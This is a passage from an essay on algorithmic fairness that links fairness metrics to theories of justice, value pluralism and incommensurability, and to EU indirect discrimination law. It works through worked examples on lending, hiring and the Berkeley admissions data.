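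Desert theories hold that people should get what they deserve, for instance for their effort or contribution. Equalised odds suits these theories if the label records what makes people deserving, because equally deserving people then have the same chance of being selected in each group. But part of what looks like merit may be luck, such as having parents who could pay for tutoring. Kuppler and colleagues think demographic parity can help here, because it keeps differences that come from group membership from affecting the allocation.

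Neither criterion ensures that the most deserving people *within* a group are chosen. Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, imagine a college whose admitted men drop out more often than its admitted women. The college could equalise precision by admitting a few women who are almost certain to drop out, while rejecting better female applicants. Favier and Calders prove that optimising performance and a fairness metric together can force software into such "cherry-picking", even if nobody intends it. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* (2022) argues more generally that fairness measures are especially likely to stop being good measures once designers turn them into targets.

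Formal equality of opportunity means that anyone may apply for a position and the best-qualified applicant gets it. Equal true positive rates and equalised odds fit this fairly well, because they compare people with the same qualifications. The philosopher John Rawls argued for a more demanding version, in which people with the same native talent and the same willingness to use it have the same chances, whatever family they were born into. Equalised odds cannot show whether this holds, because it takes people's present qualifications as given. Demographic parity comes closer, but only if talent and willingness are spread evenly across the groups. That assumption is a form of the "we're all equal" worldview.

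Strict equality of outcome requires everyone to end up with the same amount. Some scholars match it with demographic parity. Kuppler and colleagues disagree, because demographic parity equalises rates between groups and can leave individuals within each group as unequal as before. They match demographic parity with luck egalitarianism, the view that society should correct inequalities that people did not bring on themselves. Demographic parity also shares a well-known weakness with strict equality, since both can be achieved by making some people worse off and nobody better off. For example, the hiring firm could reach parity by rejecting 18 more people from Group A.

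Sufficiency theories require that everyone has enough and ignore inequalities above that level. No standard criterion captures this, because the criteria compare groups with one another rather than with a minimum. An agency that overlooked 40% of both the men and the women in serious need would have equal true positive rates, but it would still leave many people without enough.

According to priority theories, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. No standard criterion captures this either, and demographic parity can work against it. Suppose women stay unemployed longer than men because employers discriminate against them. Under demographic parity, an agency would give men and women training places at the same rate, but an agency that put the worst off first would give more places to women.

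Kuppler and colleagues conclude that metrics of equal opportunity suit only allocations based on what people deserve, not those that aim for equality, sufficiency or priority. They prefer to keep the prediction accurate and put the moral judgement in a separate rule for who gets what. For example, if women face a higher risk of unemployment, the model should show this so that the rule can give them more help.

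Their conclusion seems slightly too strong. If the label records need rather than merit, equal true positive rates mean that needy men and needy women are equally likely to get help. An agency committed to sufficiency would want to know that, though it would also have to ask how many needy people it had missed.

All five theories and most fairness metrics concern how benefits and burdens are distributed. *Fairness Across Fields* (Valença and de Souza Santos, 2026) compares 45 reviews from software engineering with 25 articles from the human sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness by how outcomes are distributed, while the articles put more weight on history, structural inequality and power.

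### When equal lending harms borrowers

Criteria also differ in their effects, which may not be the ones their supporters want. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank that lends to two groups, one of which has lower credit scores. A borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default, so a loan raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it profits on average only when that chance is above 80%. With no fairness criterion imposed, such a bank therefore makes only loans that should also raise the borrower's score.

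An invented example shows how a fairness criterion can change this. Suppose the disadvantaged group makes up 18% of applicants. For every 100 of its members, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 60% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. In the larger group, 70 of every 100 have a 90% chance and the rest have a 40% chance. The bank makes as much profit as the criterion allows, with these expected results for the disadvantaged group:

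| Criterion | Loans per 100 people | Repaid | Defaulted | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 18 | 2 | +10.5 |
| Equal true positive rates | 50 | 36 | 14 | +6 |
| Equal selection rates | 70 | 44 | 26 | −6 |

Under equal selection rates, the bank could lend to only 20% of each group, but it would turn away many profitable customers in the larger group. It makes more money by lending to 70% of each and accepting losses on the smaller, disadvantaged group. That group gets more than three times as many loans as before and 13 times as many defaults, and its average score falls.

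Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation based on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When losses were four times as large as profits, requiring equal selection rates lowered the average score of black borrowers, but requiring equal true positive rates did not. When losses were ten times as large, neither criterion lowered it. A bank facing such large losses is very cautious, so a criterion that makes it lend more can bring its lending closer to what is good for borrowers.

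Liu and colleagues also proved that no general rule identifies the better of the two criteria, because each can cause harm where the other brings improvement. If the bank's scores underestimate how well the disadvantaged group repays, the criteria cause harm in fewer situations.

The verdict on a criterion can also depend on the time horizon. Liu and colleagues followed the effects of a single round of lending. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulated lending over a longer period, in which demographic parity at first harmed the advantaged group but eventually left both groups better off. This result depended on the starting conditions.

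### Where the facts run out

The lending results suggest that choosing a criterion depends on facts as well as moral views. Two people who both want to help disadvantaged borrowers might disagree about equal selection rates only because one expects more defaults than the other. Repayment data could settle that disagreement, and software is well suited to estimating default rates, simulating policies and showing how the results change with the bank's losses.

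Whether the labels are biased is also partly a factual question. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their prediction tools are trained on records of who was arrested. Yeom and Tschantz cite evidence that black Americans are arrested more often than white Americans for the same crime, so rearrest is probably a skewed measure of reoffending. They doubt that either worldview is exactly true in practice and propose a range of intermediate ones that depend on how biased the data are.

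Whether the hiring firm meets Yeom and Tschantz's requirement can depend on the size of the bias. Its 18-point gap in selection rates would meet the requirement if the real gap in qualifications were 20 points instead of the recorded 30, but not if the real gap were 10 points. A program can check this for every possible size of the bias, and independent evidence can narrow the range.

Such evidence is limited because researchers can check a record only against other records. They might compare arrests with a survey of self-reported crimes, but respondents may lie or forget. Better data can make one worldview more plausible, but it can't measure the construct directly.

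Other parts of the choice are not factual. A college must decide which quality it wants to reward before anyone can ask how well the records measure it. Friedler and colleagues point out that a college might look for achievement at the time of application or potential at birth, or might want to admit people from different social classes at similar rates. They also describe a second reading of "we're all equal", in which the groups do differ but the college should treat them as if they did not, because the differences come from circumstances outside the applicants' control. Proving that the test scores were accurate would not refute this view.

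Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, divide the choice of a fairness metric into two steps. An auditor first justifies a particular idea of fairness for the setting, such as equality before the law in a court or access to treatment in health care, and then looks for a metric that captures it. Facts about labels and costs help mostly with the second step. In lending, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp accept that the effect on people's finances may help show which metric is most relevant, but an auditor who uses it this way already assumes that fair lending is largely about borrowers' finances.

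Even someone who accepts that has to weigh gains against losses. In the invented example, equal selection rates led to 26 more repaid loans and 24 more defaults than the bank's unconstrained policy. Equal selection rates therefore did more harm than good if a default is twice as bad as a repaid loan is good, which is the ratio used for credit scores in the model. If the two matter equally, they did slightly more good than harm. The two-to-one ratio measures changes in credit scores, which may not match the effects on borrowers' lives. A loan that ends in default can ruin a family, or it can pay for two years in a better home. In the model, refusing a loan also has no effect, although a refusal may end someone's plans to start a business.

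## Value pluralism, incommensurability and reasonable disagreement

A bank that counts a default as twice as bad as a repaid loan is good has set an exchange rate between the two. Choosing between equal error rates and equal precision seems to require an exchange rate too. People who doubt that a correct rate exists may mean that there are several basic values, that no common scale measures them, that some options cannot be ranked against each other, or that reasonable people will always disagree. These claims have different consequences for software.

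### Several basic values

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can conflict and are not reducible to one. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, explains that one value reduces to another if having the first is nothing more than having the second. Beauty would reduce to pleasure if a painting's beauty consisted only in the pleasure it gives. Monists think every value reduces to a single one, such as happiness. A monist might say that equal error rates and predictive parity matter only because they make people's lives go better. A pluralist might reply that equal error rates spread the burden of mistakes evenly, that predictive parity makes a decision equally trustworthy for each group, and that neither concern is a form of the other.

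The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who made pluralism famous, thought that people could not fully achieve all the basic values together. For example, mercy may require a judge to forgive a criminal whom justice requires the judge to punish. The conflict between fairness criteria looks similar, but it does not prove that pluralism is true, because two incompatible criteria could be imperfect measures of a single value. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes a blood thinner cannot minimise both the risk of a clot and the risk of bleeding, yet both may matter only for the patient's health.

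Pluralism also differs from relativism, the view that values are right or wrong only relative to a person or culture. "I am not a relativist," Berlin wrote, in a passage that Shunya's *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007) reproduces. He denied that preferring concentration camps to kindness is a matter of taste, like preferring coffee with or without milk. He thought the number of human values was finite, perhaps 26 or 122. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* likewise stresses that pluralists need not consider all value systems equally true. A pluralist can therefore call some fairness criteria plainly bad, and software could rule those out even if several good ones remained.

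### Scales and rankings

Two values are incommensurable if they lack a common scale. Chang traces the idea to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side can't be expressed in whole numbers. But the two lengths do have a common scale, because the real numbers include both 1 and the square root of 2. Failing to find a common scale therefore doesn't prove that none exists.

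Options can be ranked even without a scale to measure them. Someone can prefer oatmeal to cereal without being able to say by how many units, and two works of art may have no common unit of merit and still both be clearly better than a third. The philosopher Joseph Raz used "incommensurable" for a stronger idea, that neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from that difference in usage. Chang uses a separate word, "incomparable", for options that are not better, worse, equal or "on a par" (a fourth relation that Chang proposed). Parfit (1991), in *Isaiah Berlin*, accused the political philosopher John Gray of confusing the two ideas when interpreting Berlin.

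Comparisons also need a standard. One career can be better than another for financial security and worse for family life. Chang argues that even human life and good food can't be ranked in the abstract. An emergency doctor who works 16 hours a day instead of 20, and spends some of the remaining time on good meals, saves fewer lives than she could, but she has not misjudged the value of life. If Chang is right, nobody can say whether equalised odds is better than demographic parity until someone specifies what the comparison is for. A program that ranked the criteria once for courts, hospitals and banks alike would lack that specification.

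### Why reasonable people keep disagreeing

The last of the four claims is about people rather than values. In *Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) describes citizens' conflicting but reasonable religious, philosophical and moral doctrines as a basic feature of democracy. Reasonable disagreement is disagreement that persists among informed people who reason well and in good faith. Rawls attributed it to the "burdens of judgement". For example, evidence can be complex and conflicting, concepts can be vague in hard cases, and people's lives can lead them to weigh the same considerations differently. According to *Burdens of judgment* (2015), an entry in a reference work on Rawls, these explanations are also meant to discourage people from treating their own doctrine as enough to justify coercing those who reject it.

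Larmore (1994), in *Pluralism and Reasonable Disagreement*, considers it misleading that Rawls calls this disagreement "pluralism". Disagreement could persist even if one value were supreme. If everyone at a bank agreed that only borrowers' welfare mattered, they could still disagree about whether welfare means happiness or opportunity, how badly a default hurts a family and how far to trust a forecast. Conversely, values can conflict where nobody disagrees. A single official in Amsterdam might care about both sparing innocent applicants and finding errors, and be unsure how to weigh them.

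The two ideas may still be connected. Johannsen (2021), in *Species of Pluralism in Political Philosophy*, argues that value pluralism is part of the best explanation of reasonable disagreement. This is plausible, because if several values matter and nothing fixes their exact weights, careful people will weigh them differently. But the burdens of judgement do not depend on value pluralism. *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* reports that Larmore thinks Rawls's account has an advantage because it does not need such a controversial theory.

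People can reasonably disagree about a question even if it has a right answer. According to *Agnosticism and Pluralism about Justice*, citizens may regard many policies as reasonable "but only one as truly just". Software might therefore find the correct fairness criterion and still fail to convince reasonable people that it is correct. Voting is one way for them to act together despite their disagreement.

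Rawls hoped that citizens who disagreed about religion and the good life could nevertheless share a political idea of justice. Gerald Gaus, in *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, doubts this, because reasonable people also disagree about most political questions. The principles they do share are very abstract. Amsterdam, for example, could not have used the principle that a city should treat its residents as equals to decide whether to equalise the false positive share or the false discovery rate.

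### Fairness as a contested concept

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, discusses concepts whose proper use people dispute endlessly, with good arguments on several sides. Gallie imagines a sport like skittles that has no points or judges, in which the champions are the team that plays best. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction and a third on spin. Every throw needs some of each, so the supporters disagree about how much each should count. They all call their own team the champions and try to win over the others.

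Gallie sets out seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. It must express approval of some achievement, the achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts differently. Changing circumstances must be able to alter what counts as success in ways nobody can predict. People must also know that others contest their use of the concept. The last two conditions distinguish a contested concept from a confused one. People who use the concept in rival ways must all look back to a shared model, such as a team they all admire, and their competition must plausibly help sustain that model's achievement or improve on it.

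Fairness in algorithms seems to meet the first five conditions. The sixth is less certain, since a critic could say that ProPublica and Northpointe had no shared model and used one word for two things. If so, giving the two things different names should have ended the dispute. Researchers have had the names "equalised odds" and "predictive parity" for years but still disagree about which criterion a court should require, which suggests a real disagreement about how courts should treat defendants. On the seventh condition, the COMPAS dispute did lead to progress, including Chouldechova's proof.

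Gallie thinks that social justice has two main interpretations. In the first, deserving individuals receive what they are due, which is close to the theories of desert that equalised odds suits. In the second, people cooperate to produce the necessities of a worthwhile life and distribute them so that everyone who cooperates can have such a life. This is closer to sufficiency, the view that everyone should have enough, which no standard fairness criterion captures. A program that only ranks existing metrics would therefore leave out part of the dispute.

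More data would not settle the disagreement about fairness. Gallie points out that scientists have agreed-upon methods for deciding between rival hypotheses, whereas people who use a contested concept have no such methods for deciding between rival uses of it. Bowker (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, applies the idea to professionalism in medicine and concludes that rival accounts can differ without any of them being mistaken. That conclusion goes too far if it rests only on the fact that the dispute has persisted, because people can argue indefinitely about a question that has an answer.

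### The small-improvement argument

Raz gave a more precise reason to doubt that every pair of options can be ranked exactly. Suppose a person can become a successful lawyer or a successful clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one. It doesn't seem to be, so the original two careers don't seem equally good either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the general version, which Chang named the small-improvement argument.

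The argument also applies to fairness criteria. Suppose the invented hiring firm now has 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from each group, with the same base rates of 50% and 20%. It can choose among three systems:

| | System A | System A+ | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, Group A / Group B | 80% / 80% | 81% / 81% | 70% / 87.5% |
| False positive rate, Group A / Group B | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 30% / 9.4% |
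| Precision, Group A / Group B | 80% / 50% | 80.2% / 50.3% | 70% / 70% |
| Mistakes among 2,000 applicants | 400 | 393 | 400 |

System A equalises error rates. System A+ does the same but finds seven more qualified people. System B makes as many mistakes as System A and satisfies predictive parity instead. Someone who cares about both criteria might reason as follows:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
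2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B, because seven fewer mistakes in 2,000 decisions do not settle which criterion the firm should meet.
4. Therefore, A and B are not equally good. If they were, A+ would be better than B because it is better than A.

If all this is right, no method that gives each system a single score can represent how the three systems compare. The first step rules out a higher score for either A or B, so their scores must be equal. The second step requires A+ to score higher than A. But then A+ also scores higher than B, which contradicts the third step. Adding decimal places or choosing different weights cannot remove the contradiction, because each system would still get a single score.

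The steps compare the systems as ways of hiring, all things considered. If the standard were fairness alone, someone could reject step 2, because finding seven more qualified people may make a system more useful without making it fairer. Others would reject a different step. People who regard equal error rates as a right would say A is better than B. Someone who agreed with Hedden that fairness requires neither criterion might simply count mistakes, in which case A and B tie and A+ wins. The argument works only for people who think both criteria matter and who know of no exact exchange rate between them.

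### What a machine could rank

Philosophers explain such cases in different ways. In *Computing Apples and Oranges*, Sahlgren and Laitinen examine what several of these explanations imply for machine learning. In their example, a technology company hiring an ethicist uses software to rank three candidates. Alex and Bill are philosophers with well-cited publications, while Connie is a computer scientist who has worked on ethics in industry. The software ranks Alex slightly above Bill, perhaps because Alex has published one more paper. The recruiters then wonder whether it could rank Alex against Connie, even in principle.

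Donald Regan would say that one candidate is always better than the other or the two are exactly equal, and the recruiters just don't know which. If so, an ideal program could produce a full ranking of candidates or fairness criteria, and an option scoring 0.90 would really be better than one scoring 0.89. Either step 1 or step 3 of the small-improvement argument would then be false. Sahlgren and Laitinen object that ignorance may not explain every hard case. People choosing their own career can know a great deal about both options and still find the choice hard, so an exact score may give only "quasi-precision". This objection is not decisive, because people may know less about the options than they think.

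Parfit held that some comparisons are imprecise in themselves. Suppose a novelist and a poet compete for a literary prize and neither is worse than the other. A second poet may be slightly better than the first without being better than the novelist. Parfit thought this imprecision was "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts", so more information would not remove it. A program based on this view could not use the same margin of error for every comparison. It could treat a difference of seven mistakes as decisive between A and A+, which have no other important difference, but not between A+ and B.

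Chang's explanation is that the options are on a par, meaning they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Sahlgren and Laitinen illustrate Chang's argument with Don, a philosopher clearly worse than Alex and Bill, and also worse than Connie. A series of imagined philosophers, each slightly better than the last, leads from Don up to Alex. Don is comparable with Connie, and Chang thinks that one small improvement cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Alex must be comparable with Connie too. The weak point is that small steps can add up, just as losing thousands of hairs makes a person bald even though losing one does not.

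If options can be on a par or imprecisely equal, a machine should produce a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs unranked. According to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, one option is better than another if people are rationally required to prefer it, and two options are on a par if people may rationally prefer either. For the hiring firm, a program could penalize each system by the weighted sum of its gaps in precision and true positive rates, using every reasonable pair of weights. The gaps are 30 and 0 points for A, and 0 and 17.5 points for B. With a weight of 0.2 on precision and 0.8 on true positive rates, the penalties are 6 for A and 14 for B, so A does better. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, they are 18 and 7, so B does better. A+ beats A with either pair of weights, so the program could rank A+ above A and leave B unranked against both. Someone would still have to decide which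 weights were reasonable.

Such an incomplete ranking is still useful. The economist Amartya Sen proposed that a choice is justified if no available option is better. By that rule, the firm could choose A+ or B but not A. Chang thinks that a choice between options on a par can be rationally justified, but a choice between incomparable options cannot. Hsieh (2007) argues in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?* that people can justify even a choice between incomparable options.

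Partial rankings also create a problem for software that makes the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the firm uses A+ and a program switches it to B, which is on a par with A+. If the firm later loses access to A+, the program might switch it from B to A, which is also on a par with B. Each switch seems acceptable, but together they leave the firm with a worse system than it started with. Chang's solution is that people can commit to one of two options on a par, and so give themselves a reason to stick to it. A program would at least need a record of the firm's earlier choices.

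Hsieh keeps the usual three relations and explains the puzzle by arguing that some values are "clumpy". Teachers give the same grade to essays that differ slightly, and for grading purposes those essays are equally good. A machine could therefore sort systems into coarse classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable, and treat all those in a class as equal. If A, A+ and B were all acceptable, step 2 would be false at that level of detail. But small differences can still matter a great deal at the boundaries between classes. If the firm accepted at most 395 mistakes, A+'s seven fewer mistakes would put it in a higher class than both A and B. People would also have to decide how many classes to use.

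John Broome and others suspect that such cases are due to vagueness. It may be neither true nor false that A is better than B, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. If so, a program could show which rankings are possible under different precise meanings of "better", but it could not establish that one of these meanings was correct.

These theories also affect how people understand the law. In Finland, an employer may favour a candidate from an underrepresented group among applicants with "roughly the same qualifications". Sahlgren and Laitinen point out that, if Regan is right, this can mean hiring someone slightly less qualified for the sake of equality. If such candidates are on a par or in the same clump, the employer is not necessarily hiring a worse one.

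Sahlgren and Laitinen also consider whether fairness criteria themselves are on a par. Goodman, whose work they discuss, thinks that some are, and that people must therefore commit to one because nothing in the world determines which is correct. Sahlgren and Laitinen reply that this assumes too much, since fairness might, for example, require giving priority to the worst off, which would be a reason to prefer one criterion before anyone committed to it. They suggest that the criteria may be rival accounts of a single value, fairness, which people can compare and improve. But a shared standard does not guarantee an exact ranking. For example, it is hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative.

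### What trade-offs reveal

Monists can answer that people routinely trade values off. Governments decide how much to spend on workplace safety, knowing that more money would save more lives. If Amsterdam's risk scores were accurate probabilities and the city wanted to minimise harm, its threshold of 0.56 implied that a wrong flag was about 1.3 times as bad as a missed case (0.56/0.44). Enough such decisions might reveal a scale that officials use unknowingly. A program could then learn that scale and apply it more consistently than they do.

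Some values seem hard to trade off in this way. Raz imagines a person being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant, and Raz thinks that refusing to measure companionship in money is part of what makes a person capable of it. Chang is not convinced, because people who would refuse a small sum might accept a large enough one, and those who put friendship first seem to rank it above money rather than find the two incomparable.

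The monists' point about trade-offs is strong because it shows that people can act as if they had a scale. Pluralists can reply that the scale may be a product of the decision rather than its basis. Aristotle denied that money measures every value, but hinted that it could do so well enough for practical purposes. Likewise, Amsterdam's ratio of 1.3 does not show what wrong flags and missed cases are really worth, because officials could have chosen the same threshold to keep the number of investigations manageable. Even a stable exchange rate would not show that there was only one value, just as always trading two eggs for an apple does not make eggs and apples the same food.

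Small improvements provide a better test. If officials had an exact scale and were undecided between A and B because the two were equal on it, they should immediately prefer A+, a slightly improved version of A, to B. Many would probably remain undecided. A monist could again use Regan's explanation, that they were unsure what their scale implied. The test is therefore evidence against the idea that people already have a precise scale in mind, but it cannot rule out a scale they have yet to discover.

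Pluralists also appeal to regret. Finding an error in one family's application does not make up for a pointless investigation of another family, so something seems to be lost whichever criterion the city chooses. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person who chooses two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate even though they clearly prefer the vanilla.

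Monism would not guarantee an exact ranking. Even if pleasure were the only value, it might be impossible to rank the sudden joy of good news exactly against a long afternoon on a beach. By contrast, several basic values could be traded off at a precise rate. Whether software can fully rank fairness criteria therefore depends on how exact the comparisons are, not on how many values there are. Pluralism also does not settle who should choose. Richard Arneson argues in *Value pluralism does not support liberalism* that incommensurable values do not by themselves give a reason to leave people free to choose among ways of life. If he is right, anyone who wants people, not software, to choose the fairness criterion needs a further argument.

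## Contextual judgement in discrimination law

European judges use no fixed formula to decide whether an unequal result is unlawful. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, a 2021 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, calls this practice contextual equality. It argues that software cannot take over the task, because the answer depends on the circumstances of each case and because developers have no democratic authority to give it. These reasons for leaving the choice to people do not depend on how values compare, so even someone who thought that all values reduce to happiness could accept them.

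### The pension case behind indirect discrimination

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin, and the law allows very few justifications for it. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. For example, a police force that accepts only applicants taller than 1.70 metres applies the same rule to everyone but excludes most women. Wachter and colleagues expect most algorithmic cases to be indirect, because software can use stand-ins for protected characteristics that its designers left out.

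Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, trace the second idea to *Bilka*, a 1986 judgment of the European Court of Justice. Bilka, a German department store, excluded part-time workers from its pension scheme. The European treaty guaranteed equal pay for men and women but did not mention part-time workers. The Court held that the exclusion could still discriminate against women if it affected far more women than men. The company could defend the rule only by showing that it was a suitable and necessary way to meet a real business need.

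Some statistics supported Bilka, because women made up 72% of its workforce but received 81.3% of its pensions, and so appeared to do better than men. The comparison was imperfect, since the pensions went to former employees and the 72% described current ones. The Court instead looked at who worked part-time. A program that compared women's share of pensions with their share of jobs would not have detected a problem.

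### What courts settle case by case

A claimant has to show that a rule harms a protected group, or probably will, and that it harms the group significantly more than it harms comparable people. The burden of proof then shifts to the defendant. Wachter and colleagues reviewed the case law and found few fixed rules for any of these steps.

Judges first need to know whom the contested rule can affect. In one case, the Court rejected figures showing that most part-time workers in Berlin were women, because the rule applied to the whole of Germany. In another, figures for Bavaria were enough because the law covered only Bavarian civil servants. It is much less clear whom an online job advertisement can affect. If Amazon advertises a job, the relevant population could be everyone who might see the advertisement, everyone who applied or only the qualified applicants, and each would give a different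 selection rate.

The judges must also define the disadvantaged group. David Parris wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension from Trinity College Dublin. The scheme required a couple to have married or formed a civil partnership before the employee turned 60, but Parris was already over 60 when the law first let him do either. The rule therefore disadvantaged gay men above a certain age. The Court considered age and sexual orientation separately, found no discrimination on either ground and refused to combine them. Software that tested every combination of characteristics would have flagged a group that the Court did not recognise.

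The claimant then needs a comparator group, a set of people in a similar situation who fared better. Courts have had to decide whether therapists do work equal to that of pharmacists, and whether same-sex civil partners are comparable to married couples. Courts do not always agree. When a Danish lender demanded extra identification from customers born outside the EU, the European Court would not treat country of birth as a sign of ethnic origin. Sweden's Labour Court took a broader view, accepting that a language requirement could disadvantage anyone who was not Swedish, although it found the requirement justified.

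The Court usually describes how large the disadvantage must be with phrases such as "considerably more" or "far more" women than men. It has found apparent discrimination where women made up 80%, 87% and 87.9% of those affected, and one of its legal advisers thought that 60% would probably be too low. A smaller gap can count if it persists for years. The European Court of Human Rights, a separate body, has lowered the threshold for minorities such as the Roma.

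*Seymour-Smith*, a 1999 case, shows how the same disparity can look small or large depending on how it is presented. British employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met. Women were 89% as likely as men to qualify, but 38% more likely to go without protection (31.1% against 22.6%). The European Court did not think the difference considerable. When the case returned to Britain, the House of Lords decided that the gap was large and persistent enough to need a justification, and that the government had one.

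Courts are equally flexible about evidence. A German state gave priority to job applicants who had done military service, which only men had to do. The European Court regarded the disadvantage to women as obvious and asked for no statistics. In other cases, judges have ignored statistics that claimants thought convincing. Many claimants have no statistics, because employers hold the data and privacy law limits access to it.

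The last question is whether the defendant can justify the disparity. An indirectly discriminatory rule is lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by necessary and proportionate means, and the defendant must use a less discriminatory way of achieving the same aim if one exists. Weerts and colleagues warn that a court might accept an algorithm's accuracy as a justification. Accuracy would be a poor defence in a case like Amsterdam's, where it partly measured agreement with caseworkers' opinions.

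### Context and legitimacy

Anyone writing a program to apply this law would have to answer each question before knowing the facts of the case. Weerts and colleagues object to the popular picture of law as a decision tree in which main rules branch into exceptions. They point out that judges reason about a case as a whole and that the meaning of legal terms changes over time.

Satisfying a metric can also be unlawful, depending on the method. The hiring firm from earlier could reach demographic parity by rejecting 18 more people from Group A. But in *Cresco*, a case about religious holidays, the Court ruled that an employer could not restore equality by taking a benefit away from the favoured workers and had to extend it to the others. The firm could instead set a lower threshold for the disadvantaged group, but this resembles a quota. The Court has rejected automatic quotas for women while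 allowing flexible ones that take an individual man's circumstances into account.

All this is strong evidence against choosing a criterion by a fixed rule, but weaker evidence against software that makes its own judgement. Wachter and colleagues wrote that AI lacks a common-sense understanding of contextual equality, but language models can now read a case file and argue about who the right comparator is. Some of the variation between judgments is also hard to defend as sensitivity to context. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court said the "best approach" was to compare both the shares of men and women who met the condition and the shares who did not, but it then discussed only the shares who met it.

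Wachter and colleagues' argument from legitimacy is that deciding how much inequality is acceptable is a political act, and that only judges and regulators have the democratic standing to do it. Even a program that predicted every judgment correctly would lack that standing. This point about courts is not enough to support the general argument from authority, which also covers banks and employers. One practical difficulty is that courts usually rule after the harm has occurred. A bank has to set its threshold before anyone sues, so its developers will make the first decision whether or not they have the authority.

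### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues still want judges to use statistics, which courts will need more often because intuition is a poor guide to automated discrimination. People may notice that a shop refuses to hire women, but they can't see which job advertisements an algorithm never showed them.

To choose a suitable statistic, Wachter and colleagues looked at the tests that judges had already used implicitly. Let $A$ be the protected group's share of the people who got the benefit, and $D$ its share of the people who did not. Demographic disparity exists when

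$$D > A$$

This is equivalent to the group having a lower selection rate. At the hiring firm, Group B makes up 39% of the people selected (32 of 82) and 58% of those rejected (68 of 118).

Judges have also used a cruder test, which Wachter and colleagues call negative dominance:

$$D > 50\% > A$$

The protected group must now make up most of the losers and a minority of the winners. This gives sensible results for women, who are about half the population, but it fails small minorities. Suppose British employers refused to hire men with beards. About 37% of British men have facial hair and fewer than 1% of people in England and Wales are practising Sikhs, so Sikhs would make up only about 2% of the men excluded. The rule would pass the test, however hard it was on Sikhs. An employer could also pass the test by dividing women into ethnic groups until no group made up a majority of the people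 rejected.

Wachter and colleagues therefore want courts to use demographic disparity and to add conditions to it. Conditional demographic disparity compares only people who share some set of attributes $R$, such as having applied to the same department:

$$D_R > A_R$$

Their example is a famous study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 1975. The university had admitted 44% of its male applicants and 35% of its female ones. Public figures for six departments show what happens when the comparison is made within each department:

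| Department | Women among those admitted ($A_R$) | Women among those rejected ($D_R$) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 6% |
| B | 5% | 4% |
| C | 63% | 66% |
| D | 49% | 47% |
| E | 64% | 68% |
| F | 52% | 47% |
| All six together | 32% | 46% |

Across the six departments combined, women's share of the rejections was 14 percentage points higher than their share of the admissions. Within departments, it was higher only in C and E, by 3 or 4 points, and lower in the other four. In Department E, for instance, women were 94 of the 147 people admitted and 299 of the 437 rejected.

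The explanation is that men and women tended to apply to different departments. About half of the men but only 7% of the women chose Departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants. Many women applied to Department F, which admitted about 6%. Wachter and colleagues average women's share of those admitted and of those rejected across departments, giving more weight to departments with more applicants. The averages are 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, a slight difference in women's favour.

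They prefer these plain percentages to tests of statistical significance. In a system that makes millions of decisions, even a trivial gap will be statistically significant, but a judge needs to know how large the gap is. They also warn against searching through every possible subgroup, because some will show a gap by chance. An auditor should single out a group for testing only if there was already a reason to suspect bias against it.

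### Choosing the conditions

The calculation shows that the gap largely disappears if an applicant's choice of department is an acceptable explanation for it, but not that Berkeley treated women fairly. Someone might reject that explanation because teachers had steered girls away from certain subjects, or because the university gave more places to the departments that men preferred. The university might reply that it could not be responsible for what happened in schools. Both sides accept the figures in the table but disagree about what a university owes its applicants.

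A badly chosen condition can hide discrimination. Weerts and colleagues suggest that an employer who sets new recruits' pay by their previous salaries may be discriminating indirectly, because this carries the existing pay gap between men and women into the new job. An audit that compared only recruits with the same previous salary would find that men and women got the same offers. Similarly, if the Court in *Bilka* had compared only employees with the same working hours, it would have found no difference between the sexes, since the scheme excluded every part-time worker. By choosing that comparison, the Court would have assumed that the contested rule was acceptable.

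At the hiring firm, Group B's share of the rejections is 19 percentage points higher than its share of the selections when no conditions are applied. Among qualified applicants, Group B makes up 29% of those selected (16 of 56) and 29% of those rejected (4 of 14). Among unqualified applicants, it makes up 62% of both the selected and the rejected. The disparity disappears because conditioning on the true outcome turns demographic parity into equalised odds, which the firm satisfies. Choosing what to condition on can therefore involve choosing between the two criteria.

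Wachter and colleagues accept that the courts must decide which conditions are reasonable, and how much disparity is too much.

### Evidence from software, verdicts from courts

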